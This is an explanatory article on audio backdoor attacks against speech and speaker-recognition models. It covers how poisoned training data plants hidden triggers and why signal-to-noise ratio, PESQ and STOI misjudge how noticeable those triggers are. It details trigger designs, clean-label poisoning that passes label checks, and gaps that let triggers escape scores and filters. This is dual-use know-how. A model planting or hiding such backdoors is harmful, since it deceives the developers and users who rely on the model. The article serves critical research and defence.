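# Measuring the stealth of audio backdoor triggers: listening tests and objective scores

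## What does it mean to call an audio trigger stealthy?

An audio backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a speech or sound model during training. The model handles ordinary recordings normally, but gives an answer the attacker chose when a recording contains the trigger, which is a particular sound or a particular change to the sound. Researchers have built such backdoors into models that recognise spoken commands, models that identify speakers, and general-purpose acoustic models that other developers adapt to their own tasks. They often describe their triggers as stealthy, unnoticeable or imperceptible, but they mean different things by these words. Some mean that a listener could not tell the altered recording from the original. Others mean that nobody would find the altered recording odd, or that software would not reject it, and evidence for one of these claims may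 not support another.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Speech models need more recordings than most developers can collect, so they download public datasets, hire outside firms or start from a model that someone else trained. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this dependence by tampering with a small part of the training set. The attacker does not need to change the training process.

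Suppose a model must tell apart ten one-word commands. The attacker picks some recordings of "yes", "go" and other words, mixes a short whistle into each, and changes their labels to "off", the target class. The victim then trains the model as usual, adjusting it until its answers match the labels. In most of the data the spoken word determines the label, but in the altered recordings only the whistle predicts "off", so the model learns both associations. Later the attacker plays the whistle while someone says "yes", and the model outputs "off". *GDBack* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows the same steps against speaker identification, where the target class is a person and the trigger is a filter that the attacker applies to the whole recording.

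A recording without the trigger is a clean sample, and one with it is a poisoned sample. The poisoning rate is the share of the training recordings that the attacker alters. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, write it as γ, so a set of N recordings contains γN poisoned ones. The rate can be very small. Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, ran most of their tests on convolutional networks with at most 80 poisoned samples, which was 0.59% of the training data for a ten-word task. Authors do not always divide by the same total. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FlowMur*, report a default rate of 70% of the recordings of the target word, which is about 7% of the whole set if there are ten words of roughly equal frequency.

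To judge whether the attack works, researchers look at two figures together. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs, not already of the target class, that the model assigns to the attacker's target. The exclusion matters because a recording of "off" would count as a success without any backdoor. Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of ordinary recordings that the backdoored model still gets right, and it should stay close to the accuracy of a model that nobody tampered with. Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, poisoned 0.85% of a large speaker-identification set with a clicking sound. Their model then assigned 97.49% of the triggered recordings to the target speaker, while its accuracy on clean inputs was 92.14%, against 92.17% for an untouched model. A developer who tested only ordinary recordings would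 have had no reason to worry. (Papers in this field shorten both "attack success rate" and "automatic speech recognition" to ASR, a clash that Koffas and colleagues avoided by coining a different abbreviation for the first.)

### The families of trigger

An additive trigger is a sound the attacker mixes into the recording. The earliest examples were bursts of background noise or random sample values. Lan and colleagues instead use optimisation to search for the quiet noise clip that most reliably pushes a stand-in model towards the target. Other attackers choose everyday sounds such as whistles, birdsong, sirens, or the clicks of pens and keyboards, expecting that these won't make listeners suspicious. Koffas and colleagues used ultrasound, in the form of a pure tone at 21 kHz, which is above the range of human hearing.

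A transformation trigger alters the recording itself instead of adding a sound to it. The attacker may raise the pitch, change the speed or rhythm of the speech, convert the voice to another person's timbre, or run it through a guitar effect. A recording is a sum of waves at many frequencies, and a phase trigger shifts the point that each wave has reached in its cycle. The filter that Xiong and colleagues use delays some frequencies more than others and, in the ideal case, leaves the strength of every frequency unchanged. The two classes can overlap. One of the attacks by Cai and colleagues first raises the pitch of the whole clip and then inserts a brief high-pitched signal near the loudest part, where the surrounding sound helps to mask it.

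### Three claims in one word

Suppose again that an attacker has mixed an audible whistle into a recording of someone saying "yes". Almost any listener who hears it next to the clean original will tell the two apart, so its discriminability (whether a listener can tell a poisoned sample from its own clean original) is high.

Suspicion is whether a listener who has never heard the original judges the whistled recording, played by itself, to be wrong or tampered with. High discriminability does not settle this, because ordinary recordings can contain whistles, from a person or a kettle for example. Lan and colleagues use this case to argue that similarity tests are the wrong way to assess audio triggers, because a whistled clip may be quite unlike its original without being suspicious. The logic holds, although the volunteers in their own survey seldom judged the whistled clips to be clean.

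Machine detectability is whether an algorithm can flag the poisoned sample or the backdoored model. How natural the whistle sounds may not matter here, because if the attacker mixes the same whistle into every poisoned sample, a program can look for that repetition.

The distinction between the first two claims predates most of this literature. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) drew it for adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err, with no need for a backdoor. They separate an "indistinguishable perturbation", where the attacker receives an example and may make only changes that no human could detect, from a "non-suspicious input", where the attacker may supply anything that a human would take for real, and there may be no starting example. They prefer the word "indistinguishable"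 because it makes clear that the changed input is compared with a starting point.

Authors who don't separate discriminability from suspicion can reach opposite verdicts on the same trigger. *Evil Operation* (2023) rates guitar-effect triggers as poor on stealth because they change the original audio so much that human listeners would easily notice them. Lan and colleagues rate the same triggers as highly stealthy because a listener who doesn't know the original is unlikely to suspect an unusual style. Both could be right about discriminability and still disagree about suspicion, and the size of the change determines only discriminability.

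Low discriminability implies low suspicion, at least relative to clean recordings, because listeners who cannot tell a poisoned sample from its original cannot find it more suspicious under the same playback conditions. But a poisoned sample can raise little suspicion even when listeners can tell it from the original, as the whistle shows. Neither property is strong evidence that a trigger will evade software, which has access to frequencies and regularities that people do not hear.

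Some authors use "stealth" to cover other properties too. Fortier and colleagues call a trigger stealthy if it is quiet, plausible or hard to perceive, but what they report as "stealth" is accuracy on clean inputs. This measures how the model behaves when the trigger is absent, so it doesn't show how noticeable the trigger is. Cai and colleagues define stealthiness as escaping both human inspection and simple machine detection, and add that the poisoning rate should be small. A paper can call its trigger stealthy even if it meets only part of such a definition.

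### Who might catch the trigger

Each claim matters only if someone, or something, is in a position to notice. Four observers cover most of the cases.

Discriminability matters when an auditor has the clean original. The auditor might be a company that kept the master copies of recordings it paid for, or a researcher comparing a re-uploaded dataset with its first release. Because the auditor can switch back and forth between two versions of "yes", even a faint whistle could be heard. If the copies are exact digital ones, the auditor doesn't need to listen at all, since subtracting one file from the other isolates the whistle. Careful listening is useful only when the copies also differ for reasons unrelated to the trigger, such as compression. The strictest listening tests therefore simulate a situation that few observers are probably in.

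A data curator who samples the training set has no originals to compare the clips with. The curator listens to many clips from many rooms for anything that seems wrong, so the relevant claim is that the trigger doesn't arouse suspicion. The poisoning rate then matters as much as the sound. Someone who plays 100 random clips from a large set with 0.59% poisoned samples has about a 45% chance of hearing at least one of them. At 7%, the chance is above 99%, and several whistles will probably turn up. The curator could dismiss a single whistle as a recording accident, but a whistle in most of the clips for one word begins to look like a pattern.

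The curator can also check the labels. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, distinguish dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes both the recording and its label, from clean-label poisoning, in which the label stays correct. A clip of "yes" labelled "off" is suspicious however well the trigger is hidden. The attacker can avoid this by adding the whistle only to recordings of "off", as Lan and colleagues did in their comparison attacks. Such data pass a label check, and Kamel and colleagues suggest that catching them usually takes more specialised analysis, such as a search for outliers among the model's internal representations of the recordings.

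When the attacker plays the trigger aloud, stealth depends on whether bystanders notice it. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) considers an attacker who cannot edit the recording and can only make a sound that the microphone picks up along with the user's voice. The sound must be "inconspicuous", such as a dog's bark or an ambulance siren, but it need not be inaudible. Whether a sound is inconspicuous depends on the place, since a whistle may go unnoticed on a street but would draw attention in an examination hall. The trigger does not have to get past a data curator in this attack, because the attacker plants the backdoor in a published model and the victim never receives a poisoned training recording.

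There may also be no bystander to deceive. Gilmer and colleagues describe an attack on a home voice assistant in which a voicemail or television advertisement carries a hidden command. The advertisement has to sound innocent only if someone is present and listening and the device does not confirm the command out loud. In an empty room, the trigger can be as loud as the attacker likes. With many transformation triggers, the attacker must have the speech beforehand in order to alter it, so a bystander would hear a loudspeaker playing somebody's processed voice, which may seem odd in itself.

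The last observer is an automatic filter, which may inspect the incoming recording, the training set or the finished model. The simplest filters only discard frequencies that speech recognition does not need, which is enough to remove an ultrasonic tone that no person could hear. Others search for audio clips that recur across many recordings. This search can find a fixed whistle but not a rise in pitch, which adds no common clip to the recordings. Researchers have also begun to build detectors specifically for audio backdoors, such as *STEP* (2026), short for "stability-based trigger exposure profiling". A claim of low machine detectability covers only the detectors that somebody tried, so evading three of them does not show that an attacker can evade a fourth that works on a different principle.

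### Which evidence bears on which claim

Researchers use several kinds of evidence to call a trigger stealthy. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of two sounds, usually the recording and the trigger. Quality scores use formulas or models to estimate how good or intelligible a recording is. Full-reference scores, such as PESQ and STOI, compare the recording with the clean original, while no-reference scores use the recording alone. In an ABX test, a listener hears two versions, A and B, and then decides whether a third clip, X, is A or B. In a MUSHRA test, listeners rate several versions of a recording against the original. In a suspicion survey, listeners hear single clips and say whether anything is wrong with them. Researchers also use detectors, which are the filters just described.

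Papers regularly claim more than this evidence supports. *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents a signal-to-noise ratio below −3.54 dB against background noise as a demonstration that its trigger is inaudible. That ratio means the trigger has less than half the power of the noise, but power is only indirectly related to what people hear. The paper treats evasion of defences as a separate claim with its own tests. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports PESQ under the heading of stealthiness, along with automatic checks of whether the speaker and the words stay the same. The stated purpose of those checks is to get past software that examines voice and content, so the heading covers both resemblance to the original and detectability by machines, but not whether the audio would arouse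 suspicion.

| Evidence | What it compares or asks | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Power of the recording against power of the trigger | None directly; a weak hint of low discriminability for additive triggers |
| Full-reference quality scores (PESQ, STOI) | Poisoned sample against its clean original, by formula | Low discriminability, indirectly |
| No-reference quality scores | Estimated quality of the poisoned sample alone | Low suspicion, indirectly |
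| ABX test | Whether listeners can match a clip to the right version | Low discriminability |
| MUSHRA test | How far listeners mark a version down against the original | Small audible loss of quality, which is close to low discriminability |
| Suspicion survey | Whether listeners without an original think that a clip is wrong | Low suspicion |
| Detectors | Whether an algorithm flags the sample or the model | Low machine detectability, for the detectors tried |

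## What does signal-to-noise ratio say about audibility?

Signal-to-noise ratio is the easiest of these measures to compute, because it needs only the two versions of a recording and some arithmetic. A digital recording is a list of values that trace the sound wave, often 16,000 of them for each second of speech. Subtracting the clean sample from the poisoned sample, value by value, leaves the difference signal, which for an additive trigger is the trigger itself. The energy of a signal is the sum of its squared values. If x is the clean sample and d is the difference, the ratio in decibels (dB) is

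SNR = 10 log₁₀ (Σxᵢ² / Σdᵢ²)

A higher ratio means a weaker trigger relative to the recording. Every 10 dB is a factor of ten in energy, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude, the height of the wave. At 0 dB the recording and the trigger have equal energy. At 30 dB the trigger has a thousandth of the recording's energy and about 3% of its amplitude. Some papers, such as *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025), write the formula as 20 log₁₀ of a ratio of L2 norms. This gives the same result because the L2 norm is the square root of the energy.

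Energy and amplitude are easy to confuse when interpreting a signal-to-noise ratio. *SirenAttack* (2019), a paper on adversarial audio, reports an average ratio of 18.72 dB on one dataset and equates this with less than 2% distortion. That is correct for energy, because the added noise has about 1.3% of the original's energy, but it has about 12% of the original's amplitude.

### What the average covers

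Suppose an attacker adds a 0.1-second trigger to a one-second recording of "yes" and reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. This means the speech in the whole recording has 1,000 times the energy of the trigger, but the trigger overlaps with only a tenth of the recording. If the speech energy is spread evenly, the speech in that tenth has only 100 times the trigger's energy, so the ratio while the trigger plays is 20 dB.

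The ratio during the trigger is much lower if the trigger falls in a pause. If the background noise in the pause is 40 dB below the average level of the recording, the ratio is −20 dB. The trigger then has 100 times the energy of everything else a listener can hear at that moment, though the paper would still report 30 dB.

Lan and colleagues make their noise clip half as long as the recording and by default set the signal-to-noise ratio to 30 dB over the whole recording. If the speech is even, the ratio is about 27 dB while the trigger plays. But many one-word recordings have silence before and after the word, and the attack places the trigger at random, so it can land in silence, where the ratio is lower. They adjust the trigger's volume for each recording, because a slight noise that nobody notices in a noisy clip can sound harsh in a quiet one. This corrects for differences between recordings,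 but not for quiet moments within a recording.

The correction grows as the altered part gets shorter. *CommanderSong* (2018) describes an attack that hides voice commands in songs. Its listeners heard clips of about 20 seconds, of which only four or five seconds carried a command. For music of steady loudness, the signal-to-noise ratio would be 6 to 7 dB higher over the whole clip than over the altered part.

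Studies also use different reference levels. Fortier and colleagues' clicks are at the loud extreme. Each click lasts 220 milliseconds and is scaled to 0 dB against the average level of the training set, so it is as strong as typical speech. By the whole-recording formula, the same click would score about 11 dB in a three-second recording of average level. Because the click's level is fixed, a recording 10 dB quieter than average gets a click 10 dB stronger than its speech. Under Lan and colleagues' rule, the trigger would get quieter along with the recording.

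A click this strong is very probably audible, so its stealth depends on listeners not finding it suspicious. Fortier and colleagues did not test whether listeners do.

They also trained models on clicks at random ratios between −3 and +3 dB, this time scaled to each segment of speech, but the results are hard to interpret because it is unclear which end of the range is louder. They describe the range as running from a click with about twice the energy of the speech to one with half, which matches the usual formula if −3 dB is the louder click. When they discuss the results, however, they treat higher figures as louder clicks. With one target speaker, the attack success rate rose from 84.83% at −3 dB to 93.32% at +3 dB. This fits the trade-off they report between stealth and effectiveness if +3 dB is the louder click, but under the usual formula the quieter click worked better, which would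 be surprising.

In their digital tests, Yun and colleagues adjust both the length and the volume of a siren to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, so a short loud siren and a long faint one could have the same ratio. When they play the siren through a loudspeaker, they instead use a one-second siren and match its perceived loudness to that of the speech, using a standard loudness scale (LUFS). The 10 dB figure therefore does not describe the sound a bystander would hear in the room.

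Their test of unobtrusiveness checks whether the siren disturbs a model without a backdoor, so it doesn't show whether people can hear the siren either. With the siren added, the share of words such a model got wrong rose from 11.22% to 13.77% in the digital test and from 15.30% to about 25% over the air. These figures measure how much the siren interferes with speech recognition, but people can easily hear a siren in the background and still follow every word.

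### Segments, peaks and norms

One remedy for the averaging problem is the segmental signal-to-noise ratio. Researchers cut the recording into short frames, typically 10 to 30 milliseconds long, compute the ratio in decibels for each frame, and average the results, so quiet frames count as much as loud ones. For example, suppose a recording is half speech and half pause, with the pause 40 dB below the speech, and a steady hiss is added 30 dB below the speech. The ordinary ratio is about 27 dB, but the segmental ratio is 10 dB, the average of 30 dB in the speech frames and −10 dB in the pauses. *Dompteur* (2021), which describes a defence meant to force adversarial noise into the audible range, uses the segmental ratio as a stand-in for perceived quality and then checks the result with listeners.

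Segmental signal-to-noise ratio suits continuous noise better than brief triggers. A frame without any trigger is identical in the clean and triggered recordings, so its ratio is infinite. Researchers usually leave such frames out or cap the ratio, often at 35 dB. Capping can make a trigger as strong as the speaker's voice seem very faint. Suppose a 0.1-second trigger is as strong as the speech it covers in a one-second recording with a constant speech level. Its ratio is 0 dB over its own duration and 10 dB over the whole recording. With a cap of 35 dB, the segmental ratio is 31.5 dB, because nine-tenths of the frames are at the cap.

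Many papers on adversarial audio use a measure based on peaks instead. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) subtracted the peak level of the recording from the peak level of the added noise, both in decibels. The result is normally negative, and lower values mean quieter noise, the reverse of signal-to-noise ratio. Their attack on a speech-to-text system needed noise at −31 dB on average, or about 3% of the speech's peak. The 95% interval ran from −15 to −45 dB, and at −15 dB the noise reaches 18% of the peak.

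Carlini and Wagner compared −31 dB to the difference between the ambient noise of a quiet room and a person talking. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) made the same comparison for −32 dB. This comparison conveys the size of the gap, but people can hear the ambient noise of many quiet rooms once the talking stops. Carlini and Wagner warned that the metric might not be a perfect measure of distortion, but maintained that a small enough perturbation would be imperceptible.

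The peak measure is closely related to the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value in the recording. In a 16-bit file, values run from −32,768 to 32,767. When Neekhara and colleagues limited their noise to 100, it averaged −41.86 dB by the peak measure on their test recordings, and a limit of 400 gave −29.82 dB. Assuming the noise reached its limit, these figures imply that the speech typically peaked at about 12,400, so a limit of 500 would give about −28 dB, only 3 dB above Carlini and Wagner's average. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on detecting adversarial audio, calls a distortion of 500 "fairly perceptible". The papers use different recordings, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to treat a figure near −30 dB as inaudible.

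Neither the L∞ norm nor the peak measure depends on how long the noise lasts. Changing one value by 300 makes at most a tiny tick. Changing all 16,000 values in a second by 300, up or down at random, makes a continuous hiss with 16,000 times the energy, a difference of 42 dB. Both changes have the same L∞ norm. The L2 norm does increase with duration, but it doesn't depend on how loud the recording is, so the same noise has the same norm whether it is added to a shout or a whisper. Dividing by the L2 norm of the recording corrects for this, but the result is equivalent to the signal-to-noise ratio and has the same averaging problem.

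Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested such measures with 18 listeners and found them unreliable guides to what people perceive. They also found that the noise was easier to detect in the background, where nobody is speaking, than under the voice. A demonstration page for the study, under the same title, shows one reason the measures are unreliable. It gives two figures for each clip, the usual one from the peaks and another from the background alone. A clip at −32 dB by the usual measure is at −7 dB in the background. The usual measure can also rank clips in the wrong order for someone listening in the pauses, since a clip at −25 dB is at −9 dB in the background while a clip at −35 dB is at −8 dB.

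Decibel figures can also be ratios of different quantities, so the definitions are worth checking before the figures are compared. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), which shares its main title with an earlier paper by Carlini and Wagner, defines distortion as the intensity of the altered recording divided by the intensity of the original. This ratio measures whether the recording as a whole became louder or quieter. Unrelated noise 30 dB below the speech would change it by 0.004 dB, and noise 20 dB below the speech would change it by 0.04 dB.

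### Why equal energy is not equally audible

Signal-to-noise ratio is an imperfect guide to audibility even when it is measured over exactly the right stretch of audio, because hearing depends on frequency as well as energy. People hear best at a few thousand hertz, and less well at very low and very high frequencies. A loud sound also hides fainter sounds close to it in frequency and time, an effect called auditory masking. A faint hiss can disappear under the "s" of "yes", which is itself a hiss, and become audible again in the silence after the word. An attacker could put the same energy into a steady tone at a frequency where the speech is weak, and the tone would stand out even though its signal-to-noise ratio would be the same as the hiss's.

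Shaping noise to fit under the speech makes it harder to notice, but not inaudible. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), listeners compared adversarial recordings whose noise followed an estimate of the masking threshold with others whose noise was not shaped this way. They judged the shaped version less distorted 91% of the time. They could still pick out the clean original from a pair 89% of the time when the other recording had shaped noise, compared with 97% when the noise was unshaped.

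The ultrasonic tone that Koffas and colleagues used shows the opposite error, where the signal-to-noise ratio overstates how audible the trigger is. Doubling the length of the tone doubles its energy and lowers the ratio by 3 dB, but people cannot hear a 21 kHz tone however long it is. Koffas and colleagues point out that an attacker can make such a trigger as long as possible without raising suspicion.

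### Large differences that sound the same

A transformation trigger alters the recording instead of adding a sound to it, and the difference signal can have high energy even when the recording sounds unchanged. For example, if a recording is turned down to 0.9 of its amplitude, the difference is 0.1 of the original at every point. It therefore has a hundredth of the original's energy, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. The recording is only 0.9 dB quieter, which is close to the smallest change in level that people can detect. Hiss at the same ratio has a tenth of the amplitude of the speech and would be easy to hear in most quiet recordings.

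A short delay can produce a very low signal-to-noise ratio without changing how a tone sounds. If a delay shifts a pure tone by an angle φ in its cycle, the difference between the original and delayed tones has 2 − 2 cos φ times the tone's energy. At 16,000 samples per second, a 4 kHz tone has four samples per cycle, so a one-sample delay shifts it by 90 degrees. The difference then has twice the tone's energy, and the ratio is about −3 dB. The same delay gives about 22 dB for a 200 Hz tone, because it is a much smaller fraction of that tone's cycle.

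Inverting the polarity of a recording means multiplying every sample by −1. The difference between the inverted recording and the original has twice the original's amplitude and four times its energy, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about −6 dB for any recording. Played by itself, the inverted recording sounds practically the same as the original, yet its ratio is 36 dB worse than that of a trigger at 30 dB, even if that trigger is a beep in a silent pause.

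Xiong and colleagues' phase trigger is a practical example of the same problem. Their filter ideally changes only the phase, by a fixed amount at each frequency, so the formula for the delayed tone applies to each frequency separately. From the lowest frequency to the highest, the phase shift from one stage of the filter changes by a full cycle. At some frequency in between, the shift is half a cycle, which inverts that component.

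A phase change can produce a poor signal-to-noise ratio even if listeners hear nothing, but a poor ratio does not show that the change is inaudible. A filter that delays some frequencies much longer than others can smear a sharp consonant, which people may hear, and the ratio does not distinguish this from an inaudible inversion of polarity. Xiong and colleagues used speech-quality and content assessments instead of the waveform difference.

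### When the waveforms no longer line up

Signal-to-noise ratio is an even poorer guide to the audibility of speed changes. If an attacker plays a recording 1% faster, the new version is 2.5 milliseconds ahead after a quarter of a second. That is half a cycle of a 200 Hz tone, so the peaks of one wave line up with the troughs of the other, and subtracting them leaves a large difference. A quarter of a second later, the waves match again. Over a longer stretch, the two versions behave like unrelated sounds of equal strength. The difference then has about twice the energy of either, which puts the ratio near −3 dB. A 10% speed change reaches about the same ratio sooner, although it is much easier to hear.

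Changing the pitch has the same effect even if the software keeps the recording's length fixed. Raising a 200 Hz tone by 1% gives 202 Hz, and after a quarter of a second the two tones are half a cycle apart. Larger changes of rhythm can leave some samples with no counterpart to subtract. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* uses a stretching ratio of 2.0 and a squeezing ratio of 0.5. Computing a signal-to-noise ratio for two recordings of different lengths requires cutting, padding or realigning one of them first, and the result depends on which method is used.

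Signal-to-noise ratio cannot be calculated for some triggers because they add no sound to a clean recording. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to a particular person's voice, such as that of the actor Judi Dench. Her voice is part of the original speech, so there is no version without the trigger to compare it with. The paper mentions a ratio of 10 dB, but that is the level of background noise in a robustness test, in which one backdoor's success rate fell from 90.2% to 81.4%. It does not measure how noticeable the trigger is.

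### Where the ratio is still useful

The ratio works well for comparing different strengths of one additive trigger. If the trigger, its position, the recording and the averaging method stay the same, an increase from 20 to 30 dB means the attacker has cut the trigger to about a third of its amplitude. In general, the weaker version will be no easier to hear. Yun and colleagues report that their attack becomes less effective as the ratio rises but still works at 20 dB instead of 10, which helps show how far an attacker could turn down the siren. Lan and colleagues could likewise play their trigger to listeners at 20, 30 and 40 dB.

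Such a series ranks the versions but does not show when the trigger becomes inaudible. That depends on the sound, the speech around it and the playback volume, so a threshold for one trigger does not apply to another. Authors could make their figures easier to compare by reporting the ratio over the trigger's own duration, stating which reference level they use, and giving the worst recordings as well as the average. The worst recordings matter most when the trigger's position is random, because a listener may notice a single beep in a silent pause.

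## What do PESQ and STOI measure?

PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) predicts how highly listeners would rate the sound of a telephone call, and STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) predicts how much of the speech they would understand. Both compare the clean and poisoned samples after converting them into a form closer to what people hear, whereas signal-to-noise ratio counts energy even if no one could hear it. Papers on audio triggers often cite PESQ and STOI as evidence that listeners would not notice a change, but neither score predicts whether they would.

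### How PESQ works

The PESQ algorithm comes from *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001). This standard is Recommendation P.862 of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets standards for telephone networks.

PESQ first scales both recordings to the same power, measured between about 350 and 3,250 Hz. It then filters them to imitate a telephone handset and lines them up in time. To align them, it finds each stretch of speech, estimates its delay, and splits the stretch in two if the delay seems to change partway through. It can therefore correct for a network that delays half a sentence by 40 milliseconds, but it cannot stretch or squeeze the speech.

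Next, the software cuts each recording into overlapping 32-millisecond frames and computes the power at each frequency. It groups the frequencies into bands on the Bark scale, which imitates the ear by using narrow bands at low frequencies and wide ones at high frequencies. It also partly corrects for steady filtering and slow changes in volume, since these bother telephone listeners less than other faults.

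The software then converts power to loudness. If a band has power P and the quietest audible power in that band is P₀, the loudness is

L = S · (P₀ / 0.5)^γ · [(0.5 + 0.5 · P / P₀)^γ − 1]

where S is a scaling constant and γ is about 0.23 in most bands. For sounds well above the threshold, ten times the power gives only about 1.7 times the loudness.

If a band has loudness Lx in the clean recording and Ly in the other one, the disturbance is the difference between them, less an allowance for masking:

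D = sign(Ly − Lx) · max(|Ly − Lx| − 0.25 · min(Lx, Ly), 0)

A trigger that makes a band 20% louder therefore does not affect the score. Because loudness grows slowly with power, a trigger can more than double the power in a band that already contains loud speech and still fall within this allowance.

The score uses two totals. The symmetric disturbance treats added and missing sound alike. The asymmetric disturbance penalises added sound, which listeners mind more, by multiplying D by

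h = ((Py + 50) / (Px + 50))^1.2

where Px and Py are the band's power in the clean recording and the other one. The software sets h to zero if it is below 3 and caps it at 12. Only bands that gain at least about two and a half times their original power contribute, and a tone in an otherwise silent band gets the full factor of 12.

To combine the frames, the software averages the sixth powers of their disturbances over intervals of about a third of a second and takes the sixth root, so the worst frames dominate each interval. It then takes the root mean square of the intervals over the whole recording. The final score is

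PESQ = 4.5 − 0.1 · D_sym − 0.0309 · D_asym

As ITU (2023) describes, these raw scores run from −0.5 to 4.5, and a companion standard, P.862.1, converts them to a predicted mean opinion score. This is the average rating that listeners would give on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). For a raw score x, the conversion is

predicted rating = 0.999 + 4 / (1 + exp(4.6607 − 1.4945x))

A raw score of 3.0 becomes 2.82, and 2.0 becomes 1.63. If a paper reports "PESQ 2.0" without naming the scale, readers can't be sure how bad the recording is.

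The original version of PESQ covers narrowband telephony, in which the handset strongly weakens everything below 300 Hz and above 3,100 Hz. A wideband version, P.862.2, replaces the handset filter and mainly covers systems that carry 50 to 7,000 Hz. It converts raw scores using its own two constants, 3.8224 and 1.3669, so narrowband and wideband scores are not interchangeable.

### What PESQ was for, and what replaced it

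The ITU developed PESQ to test telephone networks and speech codecs, the programs that compress speech for transmission. Its developers calibrated and validated it mostly on recordings of two sentences, lasting about eight seconds in total. A one-second recording of "yes" with a whistle mixed in is very different from those recordings.

PESQ compares two recordings, but it predicts the ratings of listeners who heard each processed recording by itself and judged its quality. An auditor with the clean original can compare the two directly. A PESQ score near the ceiling therefore suggests that people would find the poisoned sample clear and pleasant, but they might still be able to tell it from the original when they hear both.

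ITU (2024) announced the deletion of P.862 and its three companion standards, which took effect in January of that year. In its proposal, the ITU had explained that PESQ cannot give accurate results when modern networks warp the timing of speech, replace lost pieces of it or continually adjust its volume. These limitations are directly relevant to some triggers. Researchers can still run the software, but the ITU now directs users to P.863, known as POLQA (perceptual objective listening quality prediction).

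The ITU first approved POLQA in 2011, and the latest edition at the time of the proposal dated from 2018. It has a narrowband mode for continuity with PESQ and a fullband mode that covers most of the range of human hearing. POLQA also takes playback level into account. It can detect when one recording runs faster than the other and resamples one of them before comparing, so its score may understate the effect of a trigger that slightly speeds up the whole recording. POLQA needs a commercial licence, which probably helps explain why academic papers still use PESQ.

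### How STOI works

Cees Taal and colleagues introduced STOI in 2010 to predict how well people would understand noisy speech after noise reduction. STOI resamples both recordings to 10,000 samples per second and cuts them into overlapping frames of 25.6 milliseconds. It then deletes from both recordings every frame in which the clean recording is more than 40 dB quieter than in its loudest frame, whatever the other recording contains there.

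The software then divides the remaining sound into 15 bands, each a third of an octave wide. The lowest is centred on 150 Hz and the highest ends near 4,300 Hz. In each band, it tracks how the amplitude rises and falls over segments of 30 frames, or 384 milliseconds, which is long enough to cover a syllable or two. These changes in amplitude carry much of the information people use to recognise words.

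Let X be the amplitudes of the clean recording in one band over one segment, and Y those of the other recording. The software first rescales Y to the same energy as X and limits how far it can exceed X at any moment:

α = √(ΣX² / ΣY²)

Y′ = min(αY, (1 + 10^(15/20)) · X)

The limit is about 6.6 times the clean amplitude. Without it, a moment in which noise already swamps the speech could keep dragging the score down as the noise became louder. The software then computes the correlation between X and Y′:

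r = Σ(X − X̄)(Y′ − Ȳ′) / √(Σ(X − X̄)² · Σ(Y′ − Ȳ′)²)

where the bars mark averages over the segment. STOI is the average of r over all bands and segments. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and higher values mean more intelligible speech.

A STOI score has to be converted to give the percentage of words that listeners understand. Taal and colleagues fitted a curve for this conversion, and for one set of English sentences a score of 0.7 corresponded to more than 90% of words understood. Most of the range from 0.7 to 1 therefore covers speech that people follow easily, though it may contain plainly audible noise.

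| Score | Main frequencies it covers | Result when a recording is compared with itself |
|---|---|---|
| PESQ, narrowband | 300 to 3,100 Hz | 4.5 raw, 4.55 after conversion |
| PESQ, wideband | 50 to 7,000 Hz | 4.64 after conversion |
| STOI | About 130 to 4,300 Hz | 1 |

### Triggers that the scores miss

In *Objective Measures of Perceptual Audio Quality Reviewed*, Torcoli, Kastner and Herre (2021) point out that researchers often use objective quality measures outside the field they were developed for, because the measures are convenient. They warn that it may be unclear whether the estimates are reliable there. For audio triggers, several errors are predictable from how PESQ and STOI compute their scores.

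PESQ scales both recordings to the same power, and STOI rescales each frequency band separately, so both scores stay at or very near the maximum if the trigger only halves the recording's amplitude. Most people would easily hear this 6 dB change if they played the two versions one after the other. STOI's rescaling also removes the effect of steady filtering within its frequency range, so a muffled recording can score almost as well as a clear one.

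A beep at 6 kHz is easy to hear, but narrowband PESQ and STOI discard it before comparing the signals. Wideband PESQ includes it. All three would miss a beep at 9 kHz, which most adults could still hear. They also miss the 21 kHz tone that Koffas and colleagues used, but people can't hear that tone either.

STOI's software deletes any frame in which the clean recording is more than 40 dB below its loudest frame. Suppose the attacker puts a beep in the silence after a word, where the background noise is 40 dB below the average level of the speech. The loudest frame is louder than that average, so the software deletes the pause along with the beep. If the background noise were only 25 dB below the speech, the software would keep the pause and the beep could lower the score. STOI is therefore most likely to miss such a trigger in recordings with the least background noise, where people are most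 likely to hear it.

PESQ keeps pauses in the middle of speech and gives them slightly more weight than the speech itself. But the ITU's reference software compares only the stretch between the first and last points where the clean recording exceeds a small fixed level, roughly 30 dB below the speech. One-word recordings have most of their silence at the start and end, so PESQ can miss a trigger there too. This is realistic, since *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* describes an earlier attack on speaker verification that adds a quiet noise directly after the speech.

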